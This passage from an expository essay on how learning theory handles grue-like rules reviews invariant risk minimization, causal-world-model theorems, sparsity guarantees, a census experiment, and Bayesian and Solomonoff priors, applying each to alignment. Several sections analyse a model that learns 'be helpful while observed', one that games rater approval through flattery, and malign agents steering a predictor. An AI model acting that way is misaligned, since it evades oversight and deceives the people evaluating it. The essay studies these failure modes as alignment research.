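where X₁ also has variance σ². The aim is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. If σ² is 10, the best linear prediction is 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂. If σ² is 20, it is 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂. A learner that pools the two environments will therefore rely almost entirely on the effect. Now suppose that someone sets X₂ to a million. The learner's prediction is wrong by more than 900,000, but the prediction "Y equals X₁" is as good as ever. It is also the only one of these formulas that stays the same when σ² changes, so a learner could find it by looking for stability.

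Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a model to find a representation of the input, Φ, such that the same classifier w on top of Φ is optimal in every training environment. Among the pairs of Φ and w that meet this condition, it picks the one with the lowest total training error. The exact condition is hard to compute, so the practical version uses a penalty instead. It multiplies the network's output by a number fixed at 1 and measures how quickly the error in each environment would change if that number changed. If a different number would reduce the error in some environment, the classifier isn't optimal there, and the penalty is positive.

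Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the aim with images of handwritten digits. The learner has to say whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), a random quarter of the labels are wrong, and each digit is red or green. The accuracy of two simple rules follows from the way they built the data:

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
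| Use only the color | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Use only the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A learner that minimizes its training error will rely on color and then fail on the test data. IRM is meant to rely instead on features whose relationship to the label is stable across environments, even though this lowers training accuracy. In simulations of linear problems with three training environments, IRM recovered the true causal weights more accurately than ordinary training did, in most cases by orders of magnitude.

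"Invariant Risk Minimization" proves a guarantee only for linear problems. If the input has d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them, the theorem needs about d − r + d/r training environments that differ in sufficiently varied ways. With d = 100 and r = 10, that is about 100 environments. The paper reports that two are often enough in experiments, but that attempts to prove a corresponding theorem for nonlinear networks were unsuccessful.

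Later work showed that this gap is serious. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld and colleagues analyze classification problems in which some hidden features keep a stable link to the label and others change with the environment. In the linear case, IRM can fail whenever there are no more environments than changing features, because a rule that uses changing features can then meet IRM's condition in every training environment and have a lower training error than the stable rule. In the nonlinear case, they construct a rule that uses only the stable features on almost all training inputs and relies on the changing ones elsewhere. Its penalty is tiny, so IRM does little to rule it out, and it fails badly once the test inputs are far enough from the training inputs. IRM was meant to prevent failures from grue-like rules such as this one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization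 Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that the practical version of IRM can do worse in new environments than ordinary training, even on simple problems modeled on the ones that motivated IRM.

Testing for invariance can reveal a misleading cue only if the cue's link to the label varies somewhere in training, and no improvement to the algorithm removes this limit. For example, if the top-left pixel is red in every training environment, then a feature x is exactly as stable across those environments as x XOR y, where y is whether that pixel is red.

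To use this approach in alignment, developers would have to train the system in environments where the signs of being observed vary, and grade its behavior correctly in all of them. They would need to do the same for every other cue the system might rely on, and a large model can rely on far more cues than developers have environments. Correct grading matters as much as varied environments, because if human graders prefer flattering answers in every environment, then flattery is an invariant predictor of approval and IRM would keep it.

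Aaronson and colleagues describe bounds that Ye and colleagues proposed in 2021. These bounds use an "expansion function" to relate a feature's stability across training environments to its stability across test environments, but applying them still requires assuming what that function is. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends the IRM approach to learning without labels, which would be useful where there are few correct judgments of conduct to use as labels.

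### Agents that survive many shifts

In Arjovsky and colleagues' framework, a rule is invariant under every permitted change to the environment if and only if it predicts Y from Y's direct causes alone. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove a related result about agents. They assume that an agent generalizes and work out what it must have learned, rather than looking for conditions that would make it generalize.

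An agent might read a barometer to decide whether to take an umbrella. Low pressure makes both rain and a low reading likely. If someone sets the needle by hand, the reading is no longer related to rain, and an agent that has only learned "low reading, take umbrella" will do badly. An agent that does well whether someone moves the needle, changes the climate or does both must somehow treat the reading as an effect of the pressure and not as a cause of the rain.

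In the theorem, a shift is an intervention that changes how some variables in the environment get their values, and an agent's regret under a shift is how far it falls short of the best possible policy there. If the agent has no regret under a large enough set of shifts, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph of the variables that affect its payoff, along with their probabilities. If its regret is small but not zero, its choices give an approximate causal model, which becomes more accurate as the regret falls.

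The proof uses the agent's choices to work out the model. Suppose that taking the umbrella is better by an unknown amount a under one shift, and leaving it at home is better by exactly 1 unit under another. In a mixture where the first shift happens with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, a perfect agent changes its decision when q · a = 1 − q. If it does so at q = 0.25, then a must be 3. Since a depends on how likely rain is, the probability of rain can be calculated from the switching point. Repeating this with other mixtures gives the rest of the model.

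The theorem assumes that a system is robust, so it doesn't guarantee that any system will generalize. Its practical use for alignment may come from applying it in reverse. If researchers could show that a system has no accurate model of some cause that matters to the outcome, they could conclude that some shift will make it perform badly. To show this, they would need a list of the causes that matter and methods for extracting a causal model from a network.

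Having a causal model also does not make a system's aims safe. Regret is measured relative to a payoff, so an agent that robustly pursued the wrong payoff would need an accurate model too. If a system's reward depends on whether graders are watching, then being watched is one of the causes of its reward. A system that performs well when this varies would have to represent whether it is being watched, and it would need the same representation to follow the rule "be helpful while observed".

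The original proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine its payoff. For example, taking an umbrella does not change the weather. This assumption excludes most of what AI agents do, since their actions change the situations they meet next. A later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* (cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, 2026), extends the result to decisions that do affect those variables. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, assumes that the agent can reach many different multi-step goals, instead of assuming that it is robust to shifts, and concludes that such an agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this line of work with theorems about robust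 decisions under uncertainty.

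## Sparsity: guarantees for rules that depend on few features

The similarity guarantees fail on the yellow pixel because they compare whole photos, and changing one pixel makes every test photo new. One could object that the pixel is irrelevant, so a change in it shouldn't count. Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem based on this objection. It requires the training and test distributions to match only on the features that the true rule and the learned rule use, and lets all other features change without limit.

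The idea predates the theorem, since Aaronson wrote "Key to solution (I think): sparsity" under the grue puzzle in his 2023 slides. In his October 2025 talk, he still presented it as an open question whether sparsity could explain the real successes of OOD generalization.

A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n available features. These features, such as separate channels for sight and sound, are defined before learning begins. The learner prefers rules that use few of them, which is one way to make Occam's razor precise.

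### Grue with two features

The paper's model of the grue puzzle has two features, the time t and the "emeraldness" e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The learner has to output 1 if the object is green and 0 if it is blue. The two competing rules are

green: f(t, e) = e,
grue: f(t, e) = e if t < T, and 1 − e otherwise.

Every training example comes from before time T, so both rules fit. But the green rule uses one feature and the grue rule uses two, so a learner restricted to 1-sparse rules can't return the grue rule.

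Such a learner could still return a rule that uses only t. The sapphires exclude "everything is green before T and blue afterwards", since they are blue before T. But they don't exclude a rule that labels objects green at the exact moments when the emeralds in the sample appeared and blue at all other times. That rule depends on one feature and fits the whole sample, but it is useless. The theory therefore has to limit how a rule can use its features as well as how many it uses, and it does so with the VC dimension.

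### The theorem and its proof

Let f be the true rule and h the learned one, and let Feat(h) be the set of features that h depends on. Let A be the union of Feat(f) and Feat(h), which contains at most 2k features. D_A is the joint distribution of the features in A under D, meaning how often each combination of their values occurs. H_k is the class of functions that the learner may apply to the k features it chooses.

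Suppose f is k-sparse. Then for some constant C, a sample of

m ≥ C · ((VCdim(H_k) + k log n) / ε) · log(1 / (δε))

training examples is enough for the following to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Every consistent k-sparse rule h has error at most ε on every test distribution D′ for which D′_A = D_A.

1. There are at most n^k ways to choose k features from n, so the k-sparse rules are a union of at most n^k copies of H_k. The paper proves that the VC dimension of this union is at most 4 VCdim(H_k) + 10k ln n.
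2. The classical VC theorem therefore applies to all the k-sparse rules together. With enough examples, every consistent one has error at most ε on D.
3. Neither h nor f depends on any feature outside A, so the features in A settle whether the two rules agree on an input.
4. Each combination of those features is as common under D′ as under D. The two rules therefore disagree equally often under both, so the error of h on D′ equals its error on D.

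The term k log n accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is small. If there are 1,000 yes-or-no features and each rule uses 3 of them, there are 166,167,000 ways to choose the features. Three yes-or-no features have 8 combinations of values, so each choice allows 2^8 = 256 rules, which makes about 4.3 × 10^10 rules in all. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the finite-class bound requires 2,908 examples. With a million features, it requires only 4,981. If rules could use all 1,000 features in any way, the same formula would require more than 10^302 examples.

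With 2,908 examples, a learner that finds any consistent three-feature rule should have at most 1 percent error, even if at least 994 of the 1,000 features behave in an entirely new way. The top-left pixel can turn yellow in every photo, for example, if it is one of those features. The discrepancy bound and the weight ratio could not give this guarantee.

### Why the learned rule's features count

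The distributions must match on more than the features that the true rule uses, as the pixel example shows. Call the animal x₁ and the pixel x₂, and suppose that half the photos show dogs in both training and testing. The distributions then match on x₁, the only feature that the true rule uses, but a learner that returns x₁ XOR x₂ is wrong about every test photo. The theorem doesn't apply to this case because x₂ belongs to Feat(h), and so to A, and the distributions don't match on A.

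The joint distribution of the features in A also has to match between training and test. Suppose the true rule is x₁ and the learned rule is x₂. The two features are always equal in training and always differ at test time, but each is 1 half the time in both. The learned rule then makes no errors in training and is wrong on every test input, even though neither feature's own distribution has changed.

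A developer cannot check the matching condition before training, because A depends on h. After training, the developer might find out which features h uses, but A also contains the features that the true rule uses, and those are unknown in most problems where a learner would be useful.

This second half of the condition covers the case in which the sparse rule is wrong. Suppose the true rule is x₁ XOR x₂, and x₂ never varies in training. A learner that prefers fewer features returns x₁ and then fails when x₂ changes. This failure does not contradict the theorem, because x₂ is now in Feat(f) and the condition fails again. But the training data is the same in both cases, so the learner cannot determine from it whether preferring fewer features gave the right rule.

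### Partial overlap and imperfect rules

Exact matching is rare, so Aaronson and colleagues also prove an approximate version. In this version, rε replaces ε in the bound, where r is the weight ratio described earlier, calculated on the features in A alone. In the three-feature example, a ratio of 0.1 raises the number of examples required from 2,908 to 29,079.

Restricting the ratio to A can give a guarantee where the ratio on whole inputs gives none. Suppose every training photo has the red pixel and every test photo has the yellow one, and dogs appear in 5 percent of the training photos and half of the test photos. The weight ratio on whole photos is 0, because no training photo has the yellow pixel. The ratio on the single feature "cat or dog" is 0.05/0.50 = 0.1, so a rule that uses only this feature has a guarantee.

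All of this assumes that some k-sparse rule is perfect. The agnostic version drops that assumption and gives

error of h on D′ ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε,

where h is a rule that does nearly as well on the training data as any k-sparse rule can. Here opt is the lowest error on D that any k-sparse rule achieves, and λ is again the best joint error, now among k-sparse rules. Let f* be the rule that achieves λ. It replaces f in the definition of A.

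The argument resembles the proof of the discrepancy bound. With enough data, the error of h on D is at most opt + rε, so the probability that h and f* disagree on D is at most opt + rε plus the error of f* on D. The probability that they disagree on D′ is at most 1/r times as large, so rε becomes ε and the other terms are divided by r. Adding the error of f* on D′ gives the bound.

Suppose the best sparse rule is wrong about 2 percent of training inputs, λ is 5 percent and ε is 1 percent. With exact matching, r is 1 and the bound is 8 percent. If r is 0.1, the bound is 71 percent, which is nearly useless. More data can make up for a small r when a perfect rule exists, but not here, because opt and λ don't shrink as examples are added. A rule that errs on 2 percent of training inputs may make all its mistakes in a situation that becomes ten times as common after release. As in the classical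 theory, the agnostic version also needs more data, and the required sample size grows with 1/(rε)².

This theorem is probably more realistic for alignment, since people disagree about good conduct and no short rule captures it perfectly. But its guarantee is much more fragile.

### When the features are arbitrary

Counting the features a rule depends on makes sense only if the features are meaningful, because the count changes with how the inputs are represented. Suppose a sensor reports the sum and difference of two quantities instead of the quantities themselves. A rule that depended on one quantity now depends on both readings, although neither the world nor the rule has changed. The first layer of a neural network often mixes its inputs in this way, and a general rotation of 1,000 coordinates can turn a rule that uses one coordinate into a rule that uses all of them.

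Aaronson and colleagues respond by counting dimensions instead of features. A k-subspace junta is a rule of the form

f(x) = g(Wx),

where x is a list of n numbers, W is a k × n matrix, and g is a yes-or-no function of k numbers. In other words, the rule calculates k weighted sums of the inputs and then looks only at those sums. A k-sparse rule is the special case in which each sum picks out a single feature. The earlier proof carries over almost word for word. If W* is the true rule's matrix, A becomes the subspace spanned by the rows of W and W*, and the guarantee holds whenever D and D′ look the same after projection onto A. The approximate and agnostic versions carry over as well.

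The bound on the VC dimension does not carry over. The proof for the sparse case counted the finitely many ways to choose k features, but there are infinitely many matrices W. Subspace juntas can have infinite VC dimension even when g comes from a class of small VC dimension. The paper proves this with a square wave, the function g(z) that equals 1 when the whole-number part of z is odd and 0 when it is even. A class that contains only this function has VC dimension 0, but the class of all rules g(w · x), where w is a list of n ≥ 2 weights whose squares sum to 1, has infinite VC dimension.

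To see why, take the points whose first coordinate is 2, 4, 8 and so on, with zeros elsewhere. Suppose we want the first three to have the labels 1, 0, 1. Write the labels as the binary fraction 0.101, which is 0.625 in decimal, and make this the first entry of w. The weighted sums are then 1.25, 2.5 and 5. Their whole-number parts, 1, 2 and 5, are odd, even and odd, so the rule gives 1, 0, 1. Each doubling shifts the binary fraction by one place and brings the next label into the units position. The same construction works for any number of points and any labels, so the class shatters sets of every size.

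The paper also cites similar constructions in which a network with only two neurons in its first layer has infinite VC dimension, even though its activation function (the function each neuron applies to its weighted sum) is smooth, bounded and always increasing.

To exclude such cases, the paper limits g to semi-algebraic rules. A rule of this kind checks t polynomial inequalities of degree at most ℓ and combines the answers with a fixed logical formula. The family includes networks built from ReLUs, a common type of neuron that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. For subspace juntas of this kind,

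VC dimension ≤ 2 (kn + t · C(k+ℓ, ℓ)) · log₂(12t(ℓ+1)),

where C(k+ℓ, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ things from k + ℓ, and also the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree ℓ in k variables. The expression in the first bracket counts the numbers needed to specify a rule. Take five quadratic inequalities on 3 weighted sums of 1,000 inputs. The matrix has 3,000 entries and each polynomial has 10 coefficients, for a total of 3,050. Five quadratics written directly in the 1,000 inputs would need about 2.5 million coefficients.

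The bound grows in proportion to n. The paper shows that this is unavoidable, because the class includes all half-spaces, which have VC dimension n + 1. Removing the dependence on a choice of coordinates therefore makes the bound much larger. With k = 3 and n = 1,000, the term for finding the relevant features rises from k ln n, or about 21, to kn, or 3,000.

The pixel example shows a further drawback. For two yes-or-no features, x XOR y equals 1 exactly when x + y equals 1, so it depends on a single weighted sum, just as x does. The two-feature grue rule also depends on a single weighted sum. If times run from 0 to M, an object is grue exactly when t + M·e is at least T and less than M + T. Counting dimensions therefore no longer favors the one-feature rule in either example. The theorem remains true, since the distributions don't match along those weighted sums.

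Restricting g to a single threshold would restore the preference for x, because no threshold on a weighted sum of x and y computes XOR, but the preference would again depend on the encoding. If the learner instead received y and z, where z is x XOR y, then z would pass the threshold test and x would not. Goodman's symmetry argument therefore still applies after the move to subspaces, because that move protects against rotations and other linear changes of vocabulary, and XOR is not linear.

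### The census experiment

Aaronson and colleagues test the idea on records from the 2024 American Community Survey, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 in a year. They train on California and test on Texas, keeping only people in the 30 occupations most common in the California data, which leaves 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. Each person has 711 columns of data, of which 287 come from the features the benchmark's designers chose for predicting income and the rest come from other prediction tasks.

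The model is logistic regression, which gives each column a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability. Training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, known as an L1 penalty. It pushes many weights to exactly zero, so a stronger penalty gives a sparser model. The experiment uses 17 penalty strengths, each with five random splits of the California data into a training part and a validation part. The scores are balanced accuracies, meaning the average of the accuracy on people above the income line and the accuracy on people below it. Some of the results were:

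| Columns with nonzero weight (average) | California validation | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaks at about 102 columns and then falls by more than nine points, while accuracy on the held-out Californians hardly changes. Someone who chose a model by its validation score in California, where the models were trained, would see almost no difference between the model with 102 columns and the one with 702, and so would miss the drop in Texas.

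The evidence for sparsity itself is weaker. The peak is very flat, and the Texas scores at 102 and 164 columns differ by only 0.02 percentage points. Most of the fall comes between 672 and 702 columns, where the penalty becomes 200 times weaker and Texas accuracy drops by 5.6 points. The 30 extra columns might be responsible, but a weaker L1 penalty also allows larger weights on the existing columns, which could do the same damage. Very sparse models also did badly in Texas, with lower accuracy at 10 columns than at 604.

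The experiment also measured how much each column changed between the states, using total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The sparser models used columns that had changed less. However, the measure for each model is the largest distance among the columns it uses, and this maximum tends to rise as a model adds columns, whichever ones they are. The state identifier, the census version of the red pixel, changed completely. It has one value for all Californians and another for all Texans, so any weight on it moves all the Texan scores in the same direction.

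Aaronson and colleagues' theorem requires the relevant features to match jointly, but the experiment compares columns one at a time, and nobody knows which features the true rule for income uses. They therefore say that the experiment illustrates an association between sparsity and accuracy in Texas but does not verify the theorem's condition.

### The user and the rater

Suppose developers train an assistant on human raters' judgments of its answers. Let x₁ be 1 if an answer is what the user wants, and x₂ be 1 if the rater approves of it. If the two always agree in training, "do what the user wants" and "do what the rater approves" both fit the data. Each rule uses one feature, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The theorem gives no guarantee either, because its condition fails as soon as users want something raters would not approve, or raters approve something users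 do not want.

The problem extends beyond toy features. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two neural networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalize differently. They conclude that standard testing can't sufficiently assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. Counting features would help only if the safe way of computing the answer reliably used fewer of them.

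A rule that tracks raters' approval may be sparser than one that tracks what the user wants. What a user wants depends on their circumstances, their plans and what happens after they follow the advice, whereas a rater with two minutes per answer may go by its tone, length and apparent confidence. If so, a stronger preference for sparsity would make a model more likely to learn the wrong rule.

Collecting cases where users and raters disagree would break the tie, as long as the labels in those cases follow the user. If the raters supply the labels, the "true rule" in the theorem is the rule for winning approval. The guarantee then applies to predicting approval, and more data makes the assistant better at that.

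A separate question is whether training produces sparse rules. In his slides, Aaronson says that deep learning enforces sparsity through the network's architecture and through weight decay, which keeps weights small by penalizing the sum of their squares. Weight decay doesn't always favor fewer features. If x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout training, putting a weight of 1 on one of them gives a penalty of 1, while putting a weight of ½ on each gives a penalty of ¼ + ¼ = ½. Weight decay alone would therefore favor a mixture of the user's wishes and the rater's approval, which gives no answer exactly when the two conflict. The L1 penalty from the census experiment is the same in both cases.

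### Rules that use "am I observed"

Sparsity helps somewhat more against "be helpful while observed". This rule uses every feature that "be helpful" uses and one more, so a preference for sparsity at least favors "be helpful". If developers knew exactly how many features "be helpful" requires and could restrict the system to that number, they would exclude "be helpful while observed", just as the two-feature model excludes grue.

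Nobody knows that number, and it is presumably large. Suppose it is 200. A limit of 201 admits the combined rule. Even a limit of 200 admits a rule that drops a feature that rarely matters in tests and uses "am I observed" instead. Such a rule would make a few extra errors in testing, but the agnostic setting allows a few errors. One extra feature among hundreds could completely change a rule's behavior after release while barely changing its sparsity.

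If the system learns the combined rule, the matching condition fails, because observation is then one of the features in A and its distribution differs between testing and use. Developers can't learn of this failure from the theorem, because its guarantee covers only distributions that match on A, and developers who don't know that the system uses observation have no reason to check that feature.

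The result is more useful as a specification. If researchers could show that a system's decisions don't depend on any sign of being observed, differences in those signs between testing and use would not matter, however large. Developers could then test in obviously artificial settings and still rely on the results, as long as the features that do affect the decisions had the same distribution as in real use. Researchers would have to identify those features inside the network, a task for interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. Even then, 20 yes-or-no features have about a million possible combinations, so checking that their joint distribution matches real use would take a lot of data.

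Problems can also arise from the true rule, which may depend on a feature that never varies in testing. For example, good conduct may depend on whether an action has irreversible effects on real people. A system that learned to ignore this feature because it was constant in training would have a sparser but worse rule.

### Who supplies the features

The theorem takes the list of features as given. In the census experiment, the list came from the survey's questionnaire, and people had already decided that age, occupation and hours worked are separate things. But a cat-and-dog classifier receives pixels. No single pixel shows whether an animal is a cat, and any decent rule depends on thousands of them, so the rule "cat" is not sparse in the pixels. The network has to construct the feature x in the pixel example.

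A broader definition of sparsity could include rules that depend on every pixel but consist of many small steps, each using only a few earlier results, much as a deep network builds shapes from edges and animals from shapes. But the theorem's matching condition applies to all the inputs a rule depends on, so for such a rule it would require nearly whole photos to match, which is the requirement sparsity was supposed to remove.

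Alternatively, we could apply the theorem to the features that a network has already learned. The guarantee then depends on which features the network learned, and it learned them from the same training data. Nothing in that data prevents the network from constructing x XOR y as one of its basic features, and in that case the sparsest rule is the grue-like one. The same problem arises with "what the user wants", which a language model has to infer because no word of its input states it.

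Sparsity therefore moves the grue puzzle from choosing a rule to choosing features. This is still progress because when people can agree on the features, as with census columns or industrial sensor readings, the theorem states exactly which changes are harmless. Alignment is close to the worst case for the theorem because the system has to construct the features of intention, approval and observation for itself.

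### Open problems

The theorems establish how many examples are enough, but they don't provide a practical way to find a sparse rule. With 1,000 features, a computer can feasibly check all 166 million sets of three, but there are more than 10^23 sets of ten. A learner can't list the candidates for subspace juntas, and Aaronson and colleagues leave an explicit algorithm for recovering the relevant subspace to future work.

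They also ask whether their VC bound for semi-algebraic subspace juntas can be tightened, whether a matching lower bound exists, and whether the dependence on k is the best possible. A tighter bound would reduce the number of examples required but would not relax the matching condition.

Two further questions are whether other extensions of PAC learning or the VC dimension could explain OOD generalization, and what role the maximum margin principle plays. Under this principle, a learner prefers rules that separate the two kinds of training example by the widest possible gap. Either another extension or the margin principle might favor the intended rule when several rules are equally sparse.

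## Bayesian priors over rules that agree on the training data

Sparsity ranks rules by how many features they use. A Bayesian learner ranks them more finely, because it gives every rule a probability before it sees any data. These probabilities are the prior, which the learner updates with the data to get a posterior. In the cat-and-dog example, the test error depended on which rule came first on the learner's list, but the classical bound was the same for every order. A prior expresses the order as probabilities, so we can calculate how much the test error depends on it.

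### Why more data leaves the odds alone

Let h₁ and h₂ be two rules and let S be the training sample. Bayes' rule gives

P(h₁ | S) / P(h₂ | S) = [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × [P(S | h₁) / P(S | h₂)].

The posterior odds between two rules are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one rule divided by its probability under the other. If both rules give the data the same probability, this ratio is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds regardless of sample size.

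One common prior gives each rule a probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the rule's shortest description in some fixed language. If "be helpful while observed" takes 10 more bits to describe than "be helpful", the prior odds are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favor of "be helpful". After a million graded examples, all of them observed, the odds are still 1,024 to 1, because both rules fit those examples equally well. By contrast, if a rule gives each example 1 percent less probability than its rival does, the odds shift against it by a factor of 1,024 in about 690 examples.

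The 10-bit preference for the correct rule comes entirely from the choice of prior. If the prior had favored the wrong rule by 10 bits, a million training examples on which the two rules agree would not have corrected it.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case worse than grue. One theory predicts when harm will occur, and the other predicts when harm will be recorded. While the recording process works, the two theories make the same predictions, so their relative odds stay at the prior. If the process ever fails, the learner sees only the faulty record, so the new data favors the wrong theory.

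### Solomonoff's prior

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to cover every pattern that a computer could produce. It treats each prediction problem as guessing the next bit of a sequence. Take a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can imitate any other computer once it has the right program. The prior weight of a sequence b is

λ_U(b) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over the minimal programs p that make U print a sequence starting with b.

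A program is minimal here if no shorter opening part of it makes U print b. A sequence gets more weight if a short program prints it, and also if many programs do. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates the hope behind this prior with a run of ten zeros. In Python, "print 0 forever" is a shorter program than "print ten zeros and then print ones", so a learner with this prior should expect another zero. By the same reasoning, it should expect the next emerald to be green.

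The length of a program depends on the machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every sequence x,

shortest program for x on U ≤ shortest program for x on V + c.

U can run any program written for V if a translator comes first, and c is the length of that translator. The two priors therefore differ by at most a constant factor. In the formal statement in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), one prior is always at least 2^(−c) times the other.

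Theorists usually ignore the constant because it doesn't grow with the data. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as standard practice in the field, whose theorems hold for every universal machine. But the difference in length between two rules that fit equally well doesn't grow with the data either. Suppose the green hypothesis takes 30 bits on one machine and the grue hypothesis takes 40, while on a second machine the lengths are reversed. The invariance theorem allows this whenever c is at least 10. The first machine gives odds of 1,024 to 1 for green, the second gives the same odds for grue, and emeralds examined before time t don't change either figure.

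This is Goodman's symmetry argument applied to machines instead of vocabularies. Neth calls the second kind of machine "gruesome" and finds nothing in Solomonoff's framework that rules it out. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), which is sympathetic to the framework, also lists grue as an unsolved problem.

Defenders reply that the choice of machine matters less over time, because two learners with different universal machines almost surely come to agree as they see more of the same sequence. The first emerald examined after t, for example, rules out either "green" or "grue" for both learners. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that changing the machine adds only a constant number of prediction errors.

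That guarantee works well for a weather forecaster, who can tolerate some errors, but poorly for a system whose first error after release might be serious. It also doesn't extend to agents that act. The same work proves that no invariance theorem can exist for AIXI, an idealized agent that chooses actions using Solomonoff's prior. With a badly chosen machine, AIXI can start out so convinced that deviating from a certain policy leads to disaster that it never deviates, and so never gets the data that would correct the belief.

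Neth adds that no algorithm can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly, so any real system would have to use an approximation, and approximations need not converge. The convergence reply therefore applies only to a learner that nobody can build. For any computable prior, one can build a sequence whose next bit is always the one to which the prior gives the lower probability. This sequence is also computable, but the prior gives it probability zero, and a learner using that prior never learns it. Two approximations can fail on different sequences of this kind, and more shared data may then drive their predictions further apart.

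### Predictors run by agents with their own aims

The prior might be unsafe even with a natural choice of machine. In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior may be "malign", meaning that much of its weight may go to programs that contain agents trying to influence whoever uses the prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument.

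1. The prior covers every program, including short programs that simulate whole universes from simple laws. Intelligent life may develop in some of these universes.
2. Some of its members might work out that people elsewhere use the prior to make important decisions.
3. They could arrange for a chosen sequence to appear at a place in their universe that is easy to specify. "Simulate this universe and read off that place" is then one of the programs in the prior.
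4. They choose a sequence that matches the users' data up to an important decision and afterwards continues in whatever way serves their own aims.
5. An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and also where in it the users' sensor is. The agents can work out for themselves which sensor is worth imitating, so their program might be shorter.

Suppose, for illustration, that the honest program takes 500 bits and the malign one takes 450. The malign program then has 2^50 times the weight, and since both programs fit the data, nothing observed before the switch reduces that ratio. The malign program is a grue-like rule, except that an agent has chosen the switching point to cause damage.

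*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use that would be exposed to this problem. A person will spend a year thinking in a sealed room, and others ask the predictor now what that person will conclude. They act on the answer long before they can check it.

Some critics see no attack here, because if our observations really are likely to come from a simulation whose operators plan to interfere, then the prior is correct and we should believe the same thing. Cole Wyeth held this view but partly gave it up in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The blogger nostalgebraist objects in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the simulated agents would have to understand the prior well enough to manipulate it while using less computation than it takes to run it. One reply in the same discussion is that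 such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. It is also unclear what happens if many groups of agents compete to push the same prediction in different directions.

The argument depends on untestable guesses about simulated civilizations, and no current AI system searches through all programs. But it illustrates well the general point that a short description does not guarantee harmless content, because a short program can produce something complicated that has aims.

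### How singular learning theory weighs solutions

A neural network's prior is usually over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, rather than over programs. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how a Bayesian learner behaves with such a prior. "Singular" refers to models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function, as they do in neural networks.

Let L be the loss, the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer) over n training examples. Take a setting w* that is the best in its neighborhood. The posterior weight of that neighborhood is proportional to e^(−F), where F is its free energy:

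F ≈ n · L(w*) + λ log n.

The first term measures fit and the second measures complexity. The local learning coefficient λ describes how much room there is around w*. For small ε, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

Suppose the network has two weights, a and b. If the extra loss is a² + b², the allowed settings form a disk of radius √ε. Its area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the extra loss is a², b has no effect, and the allowed settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. A model with d weights and no redundancy has λ = d/2, and redundancy makes λ smaller. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that "simple" in this theory means a small λ, not a small number of weights.

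The log n in the formula appears because a learner with n examples can detect differences in average loss of about 1/n. It can't rule out settings whose average loss is within that amount of the lowest, and these make up about n^(−λ) of the neighborhood. Taking −log of this fraction gives λ log n.

When two solutions have equal loss, they differ only in the second term. With a million examples, log n is 13.8, so a gap of 5 in λ makes a difference of about 69 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which gives odds of 10^30 to 1 in favor of the solution with the smaller λ. Even a gap of ½ gives odds of 1,000 to 1, about the same as a 10-bit difference in description length.

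These odds grow with the data even though both solutions fit it equally well. This is consistent with the earlier result because that result compares two exact rules, while this one compares two neighborhoods, each full of settings that are slightly wrong. More data eliminates these settings, and a neighborhood with a larger λ loses a larger share of its volume. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) derives the same growth, with odds proportional to n raised to the difference in λ, and the prior density over the weights contributes only a constant factor. The extra examples only strengthen a preference already present in the shape of the network, and they still carry no information about inputs unlike those in training.

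This gives a network a kind of built-in Occam's razor. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects this razor to description length. A million examples justify storing a weight to a precision of about 10 bits, and in a redundant model the total number of bits depends on λ instead of the number of weights. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) nonetheless treats description length and λ as separate notions of simplicity.

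According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), λ does not depend on the choice of coordinates for the weights. But it does depend on the architecture and the inputs, so the symmetry problem remains. If the solution "x" has a smaller λ than "x XOR y" in a network that classifies cats and dogs, supplying x XOR y as an input in place of x reverses the order. The architecture and the input format now play the role that the universal machine played in Solomonoff's prior. But engineers have built the architecture, so they can measure which solutions it tends to learn.

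### Simple but misaligned solutions

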